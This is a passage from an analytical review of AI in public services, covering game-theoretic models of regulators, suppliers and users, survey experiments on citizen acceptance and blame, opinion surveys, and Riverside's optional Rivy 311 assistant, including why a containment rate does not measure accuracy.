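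The simplest long-run outcomes are that nobody uses an unsafe system, everybody uses an unsafe system, or everybody uses a safe one. The last is stable only if the penalty exceeds the extra cost of safety. But vigilant users can make safety more profitable even when the penalty is smaller than that cost. In the paper's example, a sale is worth 4 to the supplier, safety costs 0.5, the penalty is 0.1 and each relationship lasts ten rounds. A safe supplier earns 3.5 per round. An unsafe one earns 3.9 per round from a user who never checks, but averages 0.39 from a user who checks and leaves after the first round. Safety is therefore more profitable if just over 11% of users are vigilant and the rest always adopt.

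Checking on suppliers benefits everyone but lowers the payoff of the users who do it. Once suppliers are safe, users who never check do slightly better than those who do, so others copy them. In the simulations, suppliers stayed safe when the loss from checking was small. When a check lowered a user's payoff by 0.5, suppliers alternated between safe and unsafe, and when it lowered the payoff by 1, they ended up offering unsafe products that nobody used. Simulated users who learned by trial and error, instead of by copying, could withstand a larger loss from checking, partly because some of them always kept trying other strategies.

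Bashir and colleagues conclude that governments should make checking easy, for example through audits and standard documentation, and keep penalties meaningful. Both would help with a chatbot that someone uses every month, but a person may claim disability benefit only once. In a game with one round, a supplier loses nothing when the user later finds out that the service was unsafe, so it has a reason to be safe only if the penalty is larger than the cost of safety. Making it easier for claimants to check the service cannot replace a penalty in that case.

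### Journalists as watchdogs

Few users can investigate a regulator or a supplier themselves. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds journalists and other commentators to the game, who can either pay to investigate or guess. They gain reputation when they make a correct recommendation and lose it when they make a wrong one.

If commentators investigate suppliers, users avoid the unsafe ones. An unsafe supplier saves a safety cost of 0.5 but loses a sale worth 4, so suppliers build safely even though regulators do nothing. If commentators investigate regulators instead, the result is much like that of conditional trust. Full cooperation is stable only if regulators' funding exceeds the cost of enforcement and the fine exceeds the cost of safety.

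Both results hold only if investigating is worthwhile for the commentator. In the paper's main example, a commentator who guesses is wrong half the time and loses 1 for each wrong recommendation. If all users follow the recommendations and an investigation costs 0.5, any reputational gain from being right is enough. If it costs 5, the gain must exceed 9, more than twice what a user gets from safe AI. Investigating a government algorithm is probably closer to the expensive case when the contract and test results are secret.

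In this model, reporting also works by leading people to refuse to use a service. But if a newspaper shows that a benefits system is wrongly rejecting people, claimants still have to apply through it. The story would have to bring about change by embarrassing a minister or prompting a lawsuit, and Balabanova and colleagues include neither in their model.

### Subsidies, fines and public participation

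Other researchers have built three-party models of particular public projects, many of them in China. These models are more relevant to public services, but their results need more careful interpretation.

In *An Evolutionary Game Analysis of AI Health Assistant Adoption*, Shang and Mi (2025) model older adults who decide whether to use an AI health assistant, platforms that choose between high quality and low cost, and a government that may pay subsidies. They conclude that enough subsidy, trust and investment can move the system from low use and poor quality to high use and good quality.

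Their basic equations do not support this. The platform receives the subsidy whether its service is good or bad, so the subsidy gives it no reason to improve. The government gets the public health benefit whenever people use the assistant, with or without a subsidy, so it only loses money by paying one. Quality and subsidies both fall to zero. With the paper's default values, older adults then stop using the assistant, because a low-quality service brings them a benefit of 0.045 at a cost of 0.2.

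The favourable result comes from a later set of equations with extra terms for competition, reputation and the signal that a subsidy sends. Even there, the government gives a subsidy of 0.7 that costs it only 0.15, and the paper states that its main diagram uses a "manual convergence force" to make every path end in full cooperation. The basic version offers the more useful lesson that paying a subsidy regardless of quality will not lead suppliers to improve it.

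Related work on care for older people is mixed. *A Regulatory Game Analysis of Smart Aging Platforms Considering Privacy Protection* cites an earlier model of public-private retirement projects in which suitable increases in both penalties and operating subsidies helped to regulate service quality. *Digital inclusion, legal governance, and the adoption of smart care services* reviews several such models and reports that excessive subsidies may lead to unintended behaviour, and that penalties and subsidies which adjust over time can lead to different outcomes from fixed ones. The difference seems plausible given the cycles described above, in which a fixed reward stops being effective as soon as it succeeds.

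*Coordinated Incentives in AI-Generated Misinformation Governance* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents the most recent model of fines. A government decides whether to regulate AI companies, which produce true or false information, and users decide whether to rely on that information. A company gains by producing true information if the cost of accuracy is less than the sum of its sales revenue, the reputation loss it avoids, the government's reward for compliance and the fine it avoids. The revenue and reputation terms count only to the extent that users rely on the information, and the reward and fine only to the extent that the government regulates.

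Li and colleagues conclude that neither regulation nor market incentives can curb misinformation alone. But their model adds the effects of the two, so a large enough fine would be enough by itself if the government always regulated. The model also assumes that the government suffers a loss whenever it fails to regulate. If that loss plus the direct benefits of regulating exceed the cost, the government always does better by regulating. Alalawi and colleagues reach the opposite result because lax regulators in their model lose nothing. The two papers disagree because they make different assumptions about whether anyone holds the regulator to account, and neither has evidence on that. Li and colleagues also assume that a company earns no sales revenue from false information, even when users believe it, which may overstate the benefit of honesty.

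*Equilibrium analysis of multi-parties of interest conflicts and game* (Zhang and Zhang, 2023) gives a favourable account of public participation in smart-city projects run by public-private partnerships. It starts from familiar failures, including "zombie apps" and breakdowns between the partners. In its model, stronger government incentives lead to a stable outcome in which the project company runs the service well and members of the public willingly help to supervise it. *Decision analysis of PPP project's parties based on deep consumer participation* cites a similar proposal, that governments should use the internet and big data to give the public more influence over private partners. By the logic of the earlier models, however, supervising takes effort from each citizen while the benefits are shared by all, so many people would probably leave it to others unless it is very easy.

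In *Research on Collaborative Governance of Smart Government Based on Blockchain Technology*, Shan, Duan and colleagues (2021) simulated how government departments, local governments and end users interact in a Beijing programme that used blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter, for government services. Supervision by local government played the leading role, and controlling costs was a key factor in whether cooperation lasted. More precisely targeted services and flatter management also helped, but the blockchain's trust mechanism had no obvious effect. At least in this simulation, affordable supervision may matter more than technology that is supposed to make trust unnecessary.

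### Assumed payoffs and missing data

The main objection to all this work is that the modellers usually choose the payoffs themselves. Alalawi and colleagues give users, suppliers and regulators the same benefit of 4, but nobody has measured whether a city and its supplier gain similar amounts from a chatbot. Shang and Mi scale most quantities to between 0 and 1 and acknowledge that they have not tested the model against behavioural or survey data. Shan and colleagues simulate a real programme, but they too explore it by assigning different parameter values.

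Small changes in these choices can reverse a result. In the reward example, enforcement is worthwhile as long as more than a quarter of suppliers are unsafe. If the reward is cut from 3 to 1.4, enforcement is never worthwhile. A reader who does not know the true reward to within a factor of two cannot tell which case applies.

These models can also contain algebra errors. Alalawi and colleagues list as stable an outcome with full trust, safe products and no enforcement, provided that unsafe AI is harmful and the fine exceeds the cost of safety. Their own equation rules this out, since a supplier that nobody checks can save the cost of safety without risking a fine. The mistake does not affect their main conclusions, but a policymaker who read only the list of stable outcomes could take this one as an argument for self-regulation.

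The assumption that players copy one another is another weakness. The replicator equation applies to very large groups whose members meet at random and imitate whoever is doing better. A national tax authority may choose among a handful of bidders and has no close equivalent in its own country to copy. Alalawi and colleagues also simulate groups of 100, in which chance affects the outcome and people sometimes copy a worse strategy. These simulations are more realistic for users than for agencies. Citizens also differ from one another, and the people who can most easily refuse a service are unlikely to be those who depend on it most.

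Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, replaced the equations with language models. They told AI agents the payoffs from Alalawi's game and had them play the user, the developer and the regulator. In single-round games, letting users judge the regulator made agents based on GPT-4o more trusting and compliant, as the theory predicts when enforcement is cheap. It had the opposite effect on agents based on Mistral Large: users refused to trust, developers broke the rules and regulators stopped enforcing them. In ten-round games, the GPT-4o agents playing developers and regulators started out cooperative but became less so. Both models are now old, and newer ones might play differently. Buscemi and colleagues compare choosing a different language model to choosing a different sample of people. Since the two samples gave opposite results, the experiment is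 weak evidence of how real citizens or officials would behave.

The modellers have a reasonable defence. Balabanova and colleagues point out that good data on the effects of different ways of regulating AI do not yet exist, and that AI may have changed by the time they do. Governments have to choose rules in the meantime. Alalawi and colleagues argue that most of the debate makes no formal predictions, and they present their model as a way to think through what policymakers must assume if they expect a given set of rules to work. Shang and Mi say theirs is mainly suited to exploration where data on individual behaviour are scarce, and they propose testing it with surveys, platform logs and comparisons between regions.

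This defence works better for some results than for others. The baseline result that enforcement never benefits the regulator follows from the structure of the payoffs and holds for any positive costs. Anyone who disagrees has to say what a lax regulator would lose, which is a useful question to ask a real agency. By contrast, the one-quarter threshold and the shares of citizens who must be able to refuse a service are only illustrations and should not guide budgets. A researcher could begin to test the underlying idea by comparing agencies that kept a staffed alternative with agencies that closed theirs, to see which continued to check their suppliers.

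## Experiments on what citizens accept and whom they blame

Game models require assumptions about what citizens gain from an AI service and when they would refuse it. In survey experiments, researchers study these questions by asking real people about randomly varied descriptions of a service.

Most of these experiments concern either acceptance or blame, and both affect how agencies and suppliers share power. For example, an agency has less reason to demand audits from its supplier if people accept a system without them, and less reason to prevent failures if people blame the supplier for them.

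### Accuracy, appeals and cost

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between options whose features vary at random, so researchers can work out how much each feature affects the choice. *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) reports a conjoint experiment with 2,143 people in the UK. Participants compared five pairs of systems for processing work visas and five for processing residents' parking permits. All the systems used AI. Some participants saw a parking scheme based on location, which left officials little discretion, while others saw one based on need and caring responsibilities, which left officials a great deal.

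The table gives the change, in percentage points, in how often people chose a system when one feature changed.

| Change in the system | Work visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises from 80% to 99% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Cost per application rises from £10 to £100 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| Applicants cannot appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| Other departments do not receive applicants' personal data | not tested | +7 | +8 |
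| A private company develops the algorithm, not the government | −5 | not tested | not tested |
| Information about the algorithm is not available | −3 | −5 | −3 |
| Officials make 75% of the decision, not 0% | +4 | +3 | +1 |

Accuracy, cost and the right to appeal mattered most. The paper lists cost as a charge to the applicant, but its sample visa screen shows a cost to the government. People may well feel differently about the two, so the cost figures are a little hard to interpret.

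Human involvement mattered little. Horvath and colleagues expected it to make up for other faults, such as low accuracy, secrecy or the lack of an appeal, but found little sign that it did. An agency that offers no appeal therefore can't expect people to accept its system just because an official takes part in each decision.

In the parking scheme based on need, people liked 25% human involvement best, and a larger role for officials brought no clear benefit. Horvath and colleagues conclude that people wanted to limit the officials' role. Perhaps people feared favouritism, but the effect was only 4 points and statistically weak.

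People who would rather deal with an official than an app did care about having a human involved. They chose a visa system in 47% of comparisons when the algorithm made the whole decision, and in 54% when officials made three-quarters of it. Knowing more about AI, measured by a short quiz, made no clear difference.

### The price of transparency

Two German conjoint studies with more than 3,000 participants seem to give a different picture. *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens' perception* (König, Felfeli and colleagues, 2022) found that people readily gave up safeguards for small gains in effectiveness. Respondents could choose one of two algorithms for predicting burglaries or skin cancer, or no algorithm. The algorithms differed in annual cost per household, whether stakeholders had a say in the design, who could examine how they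 worked, and their true positive rate, which is the share of actual burglaries or cancers that an algorithm predicts.

On average, people preferred an algorithm that predicted only 10 in 100 burglaries to no algorithm at all. This held even if the algorithm cost each household €6 a year, stakeholders had no say and only the software company knew how it worked.

Transparency raised support about as much as an extra 4 percentage points of effectiveness when the algorithms predicted 5% to 15% of cases, and about as much as an extra 6 points when they predicted 85% to 95%. But people didn't distinguish between weak and strong forms of transparency. Letting the police see roughly how an algorithm worked won as much support as having independent experts test it thoroughly. Asking stakeholders for their opinion likewise won as much support as asking for their consent.

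Whether 4 or 6 percentage points is a small gain depends on the starting point. An algorithm that improves from predicting 5 in 100 burglaries to predicting 9 catches nearly twice as many. One that improves from finding 85 in 100 cancers to finding 91 misses 9 instead of 15. People who want gains that large in return for giving up transparency seem to value transparency.

Respondents also seemed to have no fixed idea of what counts as good performance. Those who saw algorithms that missed at least 85% of cases were no more inclined to reject them than those who saw algorithms that missed at most 15%. Telling people that human experts predicted only 2.1% of burglaries made no difference either. König and colleagues warn that policymakers probably have a lot of leeway to present a system as effective. The number of percentage points of performance that respondents would give up for transparency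 may also depend on the range of figures the researchers chose to show.

### Why people value appeals more than openness

The British and German results agree more than they first appear to. For visas, 19 extra points of accuracy raised a system's support by 18 points, while openness about the algorithm raised it by 3. Openness was therefore worth about 3 points of accuracy. The same calculation gives about 6 points for the parking scheme with little discretion and 5 for the other, close to the German figures. (Accuracy and the true positive rate are different measures, so the match is partly luck.)

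The main difference is that König and colleagues didn't offer a right to appeal. In the British experiment, participants valued an appeal as much as about 10 percentage points of accuracy for visas and 14 for parking permits that involved little discretion. For permits that involved much discretion, they valued it slightly more than an increase in accuracy from 80% to 99%.

This preference makes sense from a citizen's point of view, because people without technical training can do little with information about how an algorithm works, but anyone can appeal a wrong decision. The German respondents may also have pictured themselves as patients or burglary victims, who gain from better predictions, rather than as people the police stop because of a prediction. König and colleagues acknowledge that people might care more about transparency if an algorithm had harmed them. That would fit Dong and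 colleagues' finding that welfare claimants are less willing than others to accept AI in welfare decisions.

Public opinion is therefore more likely to push agencies towards offering appeals than towards demanding audit rights from suppliers. Yet appeals may not work well without those rights, because an official can't easily correct a decision if the supplier won't explain how the system reached it.

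### Three risks of handing work to AI

A conjoint experiment presents each safeguard as a line in a table. A vignette experiment gives people a short description, which can explain what happens when a safeguard is missing. Wuttke and colleagues used a vignette experiment to study three risks. Low assessability means people can't find out how a system reaches its decisions. Dependency means the government can no longer manage without the system. Low contestability means people have no effective way to challenge a decision.

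Wuttke and colleagues analysed answers from 1,198 people in the UK. Each person read about tax administration, welfare benefits and bail decisions, in random order. Each description said that humans did the work, that AI brought benefits such as faster and more consistent decisions, or that AI brought those benefits and one of the risks.

In the dependency version of the welfare text, the agency had dismissed so many officials that the rest could barely correct the AI's mistakes. In the contestability version, overwhelmed officials approved most decisions without a meaningful review, and AI handled the first stage of any appeal. In the assessability version, the developer refused to disclose the system's data and rules, and even the agency didn't know precisely how the system made decisions.

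After each text, people answered questions about how much they trusted government and how much they felt they had lost control over decisions that affect them. Both scales run from 1 to 7.

| Version | Trust in government | Feeling of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Humans do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI with benefits and dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits and low contestability | 2.76 | 5.36 |
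| AI with benefits and low assessability | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Describing the benefits of AI raised trust by half a point but also made people feel less in control. When the description also mentioned any of the risks, trust fell below its level under human officials, and the feeling of lost control rose by more than a point. Between 66% and 71% of people who read about a risk wanted the government to use less AI.

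Wuttke and colleagues describe a possible "failure by success", in which early gains lead governments to use more AI until its hidden drawbacks become obvious. The results are consistent with this, but they come from a survey that took most people less than ten minutes, so they show how people react to different texts and not how opinion changes as a service ages.

Wuttke and colleagues report that 45.4% of people who read the human version wanted more AI in government, and that 45.4% of them felt a lack of control. One of these identical figures may be a copying error. The appendix doesn't list the shares for each version, but its separate models for tax, welfare and bail imply that about 45%, 55% and 32% wanted more AI, or 44% on average, so the figure for AI is probably right. The figure for control is plausible because the average score on that question was just above the midpoint of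 the scale, but confirming it would require the raw data. The averages in the table don't depend on either figure.

The wording of the texts is a bigger problem. They described the human services as slow and prone to error. A standard welfare application often took four to six weeks, or several months in a downturn, and AI cut this to days. Trust may have risen simply because the service got faster. The versions that mentioned risks described serious failures in emotive language, such as a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus" in the tax example.

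Wuttke and colleagues also didn't include a human-run office that gave no reasons or made appeals nearly impossible. Such an office would probably lose people's trust too, so the experiment can't separate dislike of AI from dislike of bad administration. It can't reliably rank the three risks either. For tax and welfare, both the dependency and contestability versions mention large staff cuts, which may partly explain why their effects were so similar.

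The effects on trust were weaker for welfare than for tax or bail. In the welfare case, trust was 0.24 points lower with dependency than with human officials and 0.20 points lower with low contestability, but either difference could plausibly be due to chance. Low assessability had a clearer effect, lowering trust by 0.40 points. Each risk still increased the feeling of lost control by more than a point.

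Secrecy seems to matter more to people when someone explains its consequences. In the British permit experiment, secrecy appeared as one line in a table and reduced support for a system by only 3 to 5 points. In Wuttke and colleagues' experiment, a paragraph about a secretive supplier and possible hidden bias reduced trust to well below its level under human officials. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that journalists and auditors could create public pressure for transparency by explaining what can go wrong without it.

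### Blame when the supplier built the system

Blame is one of the few penalties that citizens can impose directly. Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, tested whether AI reduces blame. In their experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands, participants held public organisations no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by humans. But they held an organisation less responsible when an outside developer had built the algorithm than when the organisation had built it itself.

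An agency thus can't escape responsibility by blaming an AI system, but it may escape some of it by buying the system from someone else. This is a bad incentive, because an agency usually knows less about a system it bought than about one it built. It therefore needs to check the bought system more carefully, yet it would face less blame for failing to do so.

Research on ordinary contracts gives mixed evidence on whether outsourcing protects politicians from blame. In *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure* (2016), James, Jilke and colleagues showed 1,000 people in England photographs of badly maintained streets in a fictional town. One group was not told who managed street maintenance. The others read that it was managed by local politicians, a unit inside the local government or a private firm. Everyone then rated local politicians' blame from 0 to 100.

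Average blame was 75.4 with no information, 80.6 when politicians managed the work, 76.4 when an internal unit did and 77.9 when a private firm did. Politicians clearly received more blame when they managed the work themselves than when they left it to an internal unit or when no information was given. Hiring a private firm did not significantly reduce blame compared with either politicians managing the work or no information.

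James and colleagues conclude that politicians can reduce blame by delegating to public managers but not by contracting out. The data only weakly support that contrast, because the difference in blame between the internal unit and the private firm was not statistically significant. Using the firm lowered blame by 2.7 points compared with politicians managing the work, with a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so the true effect could have been anything from a fall of about 6 points to no fall.

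*A cross-cultural replication of “citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure”* (2025) repeated the experiment with 3,600 people in the original Western setting and in Hong Kong and South Korea. This time, contracting out to a private firm did reduce blame, contrary to the original paper's conclusion. The findings conflict less than the conclusions, because the original result was compatible with a modest fall in blame. Both papers find that politicians can reduce blame by telling people that they have delegated the work. The effects were typically weaker in East Asia, as the researchers had expected because of cultural differences.

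American experiments also suggest that outsourcing shifts some of the blame away from government. In *Where Do Citizens Place Blame for Service Delivery Failure?*, Lee and Kim (2024) surveyed more than 1,500 people, who blamed public bodies less when a public-private partnership delivered a failed service than when the government delivered it alone. Involving citizens in the design of the service also reduced blame on the government, but only when the government delivered it directly.

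Hung and Porumbescu studied unequal treatment in an experiment with 1,034 Americans. Contracting out shifted some, but not all, of the responsibility from the government to the contractor. Telling people that the unequal treatment resulted from efforts to be more efficient did not change whom they blamed. People who favour cheap systems in a conjoint experiment may therefore still reject cost as an excuse for discrimination.

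Politicians who outsource a service still receive much of the blame when it goes badly. In the English experiment, average blame stayed above 75 out of 100 whoever managed the streets. But James and colleagues point out that people usually have to be very dissatisfied before they complain or vote against incumbents, so even slightly less blame might keep some of them from acting. The experiment did not measure complaints or votes.

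Of these blame experiments, the Dutch one is the most relevant to AI because it involved an algorithm. But it varied who developed the algorithm, which is a narrower question than who runs the whole service. An agency might buy a model from a supplier and operate it with its own staff, or it might outsource both development and operation.

### Who should explain an AI decision

Researchers in China asked 978 people on a survey platform to judge arrangements for explaining welfare decisions made with the help of AI. The arrangements varied in who gave the explanation (the AI system, its developer or the official who operated it) and who could demand it (political leaders, experts or citizens).

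Participants considered humans more legitimate explainers than AI systems, and officials more legitimate explainers than developers. They considered citizens the most legitimate people to demand an explanation. The researchers had expected experts to rank higher because ordinary people may struggle to understand the technology.

These preferences may be hard to satisfy because people want to hear from the official, but the developer often knows more about why the system produced a particular result. A contract could require the supplier to give officials the information they need, in terms they can pass on. Experts could also advise citizens who question a decision. Even then, the official may be able to explain only how the system works in general, when a claimant wants to know why it rejected her.

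The experiment measured which arrangements people considered legitimate, not whom they wanted to punish. Someone could want the official to give the explanation and still expect the supplier to pay for the damage.

### When people trust the company more

British participants were less willing to accept a visa system if a private company had developed the algorithm. In Kenya, a company's name made people more willing to use a government service. In *Building trust through messaging and new e-government services in Kenya*, Chen, Kombo and colleagues (2026) studied My County Hub, an online portal for paying for parking, business permits and other county services. The portal doesn't rely on AI, but the study is relevant to AI services that governments provide with companies people trust.

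Counties were developing the portal with Safaricom, Kenya's largest telecommunications company. Chen and colleagues told 11,290 people in and around Nairobi that the portal came from their county government, from Safaricom or from both. They then asked how much people trusted the county government and whether they would use the portal.

On average, mentioning the partnership with Safaricom raised trust in the county government no more than mentioning the government alone, though the researchers had hoped to find that a trusted company could pass some of its reputation on to the government. People who heard only about Safaricom were more willing to use the portal but trusted the government less. This effect was concentrated among people who already distrusted the government. Among those who already trusted both partners, the partnership message produced more trust in the government than either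 of the other messages did.

An agency that relies on a supplier's good name to attract users may therefore lose credit for the service. Together with the blame experiments, this suggests that a prominent supplier may take some of the blame when a service fails and some of the credit when it works. Agencies would then have a reason to promote the supplier's name if they fear failure, or their own if they want to build trust. The evidence on blame and the evidence on credit come from different countries and services, so this trade-off is only a plausible guess.

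The Kenyan sample was large but unusual. Because participants recruited one another, over 90% were under 35, 70% were men and 43% were students. They were also more trusting than Kenyans in other surveys. Safaricom is also an unusual private supplier, since the Kenyan government owns 35% of it.

### From imagined services to real ones

The Kenyan experiment comes closest to a field trial, because the portal was real and participants could click to learn more about it. But Chen and colleagues measured interest in the portal, not whether people used it. The other experiments used imaginary cases, so they can't show how many people would avoid a real AI service, appeal against its decisions or vote differently because of it.

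Participants also had more choice than many claimants do, and better information than most citizens. The British permit experiment stated each algorithm's accuracy as a fact, but a real agency may not have measured it, and the supplier may have a reason to exaggerate it. Listing an appeal in a table doesn't show participants that a real appeal might take months. People also can't shift blame to a contractor they have never heard of. When James and colleagues checked the websites of 20 English local governments, they found only two that mentioned that a private firm managed street maintenance.

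Some of the answers may be out of date. Horvath and colleagues surveyed people in December 2019, almost three years before ChatGPT appeared, and described AI to them as a set of rules for processing data automatically. People who now use chatbots every day might be more comfortable with AI in government, or more aware of its mistakes. The preference for appeals over technical information may have changed less, because it depends less on what people think AI is.

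An agency could learn more by varying parts of a real service at random. For example, it could tell some applicants more clearly that AI will help decide their case, or make the appeal form easier to find in some of its letters. Everyone would keep the same right to appeal. The agency could compare how many people in each group completed their applications, how many appealed and how many won. If making the form easier to find led to many more successful appeals, that would show that the system had been making mistakes that people had not challenged.

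## Surveys of citizens and records of how they use AI services

Representative surveys measure how common an opinion about an AI service is, and records of calls and clicks give some evidence of what people do. Experiments can show what sways people's opinions, but not how common those opinions are or whether people act on them.

### Opinions on different services

The most detailed British figures come from the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey run with the Alan Turing Institute. In October and November 2024, the institutes questioned 3,513 UK residents from a randomly recruited panel. They included extra people who had low incomes, few digital skills, or Black or Asian backgrounds, then weighted the answers to match the population. Respondents said how beneficial they thought each of eight uses of AI would be and, in a separate question, how much it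 concerned them. The table shows the results for five of the eight uses.

| Use of AI | Had heard of it | Thought it beneficial | Were concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in policing | 90% | 91% | 39% |
| General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT | 61% | 63% | 47% |
| Robotic care assistants | 24% | 55% | 58% |
| Assessing eligibility for welfare benefits | 18% | 47% | 59% |
| Mental health chatbots | 25% | 36% | 63% |

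Fewer than one person in five had heard of AI that assesses benefit claims, so most answers about it were first impressions. Concern about this use had risen from 44% two years earlier, though the earlier survey questioned different people and left out Northern Ireland.

When asked about specific drawbacks of AI in welfare, 60% of respondents worried that officials would rely on it too heavily, the same share worried that it would take less account of individual circumstances, and 52% thought it would be hard to tell who was responsible for a mistake. Only 14% thought AI would discriminate more than welfare officers do, while 39% thought it would discriminate less.

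The survey also found that 62% of people wanted an explanation to accompany every AI decision, and only 8% thought accuracy was more important. Participants in the British visa and parking experiments, by contrast, cared far more about accuracy than about information on the algorithm. These results may be compatible, because an explanation of your own rejected claim is more useful than general information about an algorithm, and the survey question didn't say how much accuracy people would lose. Someone who always wants an explanation might change her mind if it meant 15 more wrong decisions in every 100. The survey and the experiments agree on appeals. In the survey, 65% said that a way to appeal AI decisions would make them more comfortable with AI.

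In the survey, 83% of respondents said they would be concerned if public bodies shared data about them with private companies to train AI systems. Most citizens would therefore dislike a deal in which an agency lets its supplier reuse claimants' records in exchange for a lower price.

In its 2025 trust survey, the OECD asked people in its member countries a more general question about government AI: "how confident are you that they will achieve the following outcomes?" It listed six outcomes, including lower costs and fair treatment, and counted answers of 6 or more out of 10 as confident. On average, 35% of people were confident of none of the six and 22% were confident of five or six. Confidence that the government would regulate new technology appropriately was the strongest predictor of a favourable view.

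A separate OECD survey in 2024, which Thomas says sampled 27,000 people in 27 countries, asked about using AI to help process and approve applications for social programmes. Some 40% thought this would be good for users, 25% thought it would not, and 30% were unsure. These answers are a little less favourable than the British ones on welfare, but the British question offered different choices.

### Who is more sceptical

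In the Ada Lovelace survey, people with low incomes viewed most of the eight uses less favourably, even after the researchers allowed for age, education and digital skills. Among people with low incomes, 68% were uncomfortable with AI making decisions that affect their lives, compared with 63% overall.

Among Black respondents, 71% were concerned about AI in welfare decisions, compared with 59% overall. Only 198 Black people took part, so the margin of error for this group is at least 6 points, about half the size of the gap. Once the researchers adjusted for income and other characteristics, being Black no longer clearly predicted a less favourable view of AI, so part of the gap may come from differences in circumstances.

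Age and education mattered more in the OECD's results. Among people under 30, 24% were confident of none of the six outcomes, compared with 41% of those aged 50 or over. The share was 42% among people with less formal education and 28% among the highly educated. Among people with financial worries it was 37%, only slightly above the average.

The Ada Lovelace survey didn't report results by disability or by whether people claim benefits. The best evidence on claimants is still the experiments by Dong and colleagues, in which claimants were less willing than others to accept AI in welfare decisions. There is good evidence on disabled people's digital skills, but not on their opinions of government AI. Britain's technology ministry, DSIT (2026), surveyed 30,698 adults between November 2025 and March 2026 and found that 59% of disabled adults could complete most digital tasks without difficulty,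 compared with 82% of other adults. Among people aged 85 or over, the figure was 13%, and fewer than half had used the internet in the previous three months. These groups would lose most if an agency replaced its phone line with a website.

### Worried people still use AI

People often use technology that worries them. In the DSIT survey, 74% of adults were concerned that information from AI might be inaccurate, yet 56% had used a chatbot or similar tool in the previous three months, so at least 30% must have been both concerned and recent users. Perhaps they used these tools only for things that didn't matter much, or checked the answers.

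In government services, the gap between use and acceptance may reflect a lack of alternatives. About half of the people in the OECD's 2024 survey used digital tools most or all of the time to reach public services, while four in ten still preferred to apply on paper or in person, according to Frey and Thomas. In Iceland, more than 40% of people have low confidence in their government's use of AI, although its chatbot Askur reportedly handles 90% of citizens' correspondence. High usage is therefore not reliable evidence that citizens accept a service.

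Opinions may also depend on the tool and on what it would replace. The British innovation charity Nesta brings together more than 100 representative members of the public to discuss particular tools. One was Magic Notes, which writes up social workers' meetings. After discussing it, 74% of participants thought its benefits outweighed its risks, as reported in Think Digital Partners' *Public trust in AI for public services remains low survey warns* (2025). Only 13% had been satisfied with how social care worked, so they may have been comparing the tool with a service they already disliked. Magic Notes also leaves the decisions to social workers.

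Nesta separately commissioned a poll of 2,050 UK adults. Just over half wanted the government to consult the public before introducing AI in public services. When asked what should matter more in the decision, 46% chose public support and 18% chose saving money. The agencies tend to put saving money ahead of public support when they adopt AI.

### Riverside's optional assistant

Riverside, California, has published figures on what people do when they have a real choice. In November 2025 the city announced Rivy, an AI assistant that answers questions on the city's website and on 311, its phone line for information and non-emergency requests. The supplier's copy of the announcement, Druid AI's *City of Riverside launches “Rivy” AI Chat and Voice Assistant* (2025), quotes Chuck Conder, a city politician, calling Rivy "an addition, not a substitution".

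Callers press 1 for a city employee or 2 for Rivy, which can answer questions, take or track service requests and check for power outages. Anyone who picks Rivy can switch to a person at any time. George Khalil, the city's chief innovation officer, says the city offers a choice because people complained about agencies elsewhere that they could contact only through AI.

By December 2026, Rivy had taken 8,919 calls and city staff about 129,000, according to TechSpot's *A California city built a $50,000 AI for its 311 line* (2026), which relays a local newspaper's report of a council committee meeting. Rivy's share was therefore about 6.5%, much lower than opinion surveys would suggest. In a 2024 survey by the research firm Gartner, which TechSpot also cites, 64% of customers said they would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service, so about a third did not object.

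The 6.5% figure is a share of calls, so a few people who ring often could affect it. It is also accurate only if both totals cover the same period, which TechSpot doesn't state. If Rivy was available for only half the period in which staff took their 129,000 calls, its share during that time would be about 12%, and staff would still have taken a large majority of calls.

Rivy costs the city around $50,000 a year. If its calls came in over roughly a year, that is about $5.60 per call, or $7.50 for each call that never reached a person. The cost per call is probably lower because the website assistant presumably shares the budget. Whether Rivy saves money depends on what a call to staff costs and how many of Rivy's callers have to call again.

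### Containment and accuracy

About 75% of calls to Rivy stayed with it, and the other 25% went to a person. Khalil gave the 75% figure, called a containment rate, when someone at the meeting asked how accurate Rivy was, but it doesn't measure accuracy. A caller who gets a wrong answer and believes it counts as contained. A caller who hangs up in frustration may also count, depending on how the system keeps its records.

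Suppose two assistants take 1,000 calls each, with these invented results:

| What happens to the call | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant gives the right answer | 450 | 560 |
| The assistant gives a wrong answer, which the caller believes | 180 | 20 |
| The caller gives up and hangs up | 120 | 20 |
| The assistant passes the call to a person | 250 | 400 |
| **Containment rate** | **75%** | **60%** |
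| **Share of answers that are right** | **71%** | **97%** |

Assistant A has the higher containment rate, but 300 of its callers leave without a right answer, compared with 40 of Assistant B's. Some of those 300 will call again, and if they choose the assistant a second time and believe another wrong answer, its containment rate goes up.

TechSpot suggests that the quarter of callers who went on to speak to a person lacked confidence in Rivy's answers or no longer wanted to talk to a machine. That may be right, but transferring a call to a person can also be the right choice. Assistant B transfers calls more often than Assistant A because it doesn't guess.

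An informal test of Rivy's website version shows how a contained conversation can fail. For Raincross Gazette's *Riverside Introduces New AI Assistant to Website*, a reporter asked it a handful of questions soon after it appeared. It gave detailed answers about the city's history and public art, but when the reporter asked for help with a lost dog, it suggested asking about meetings or events instead. A real dog owner would probably have closed the window, and a system that counts only transfers would have recorded the conversation as a success. The test was small and the city has since added functions, so it is weak evidence of Rivy's current accuracy.

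To measure accuracy, the city could have staff review a random sample of a few hundred calls each month and mark each answer right or wrong. It could also count how many people call again about the same problem within a week, and check whether the requests that Rivy logs lead to repairs. The city should secure access to recordings and call records in its contract, but it doesn't need access to the supplier's model for these checks.

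### What other authorities measured

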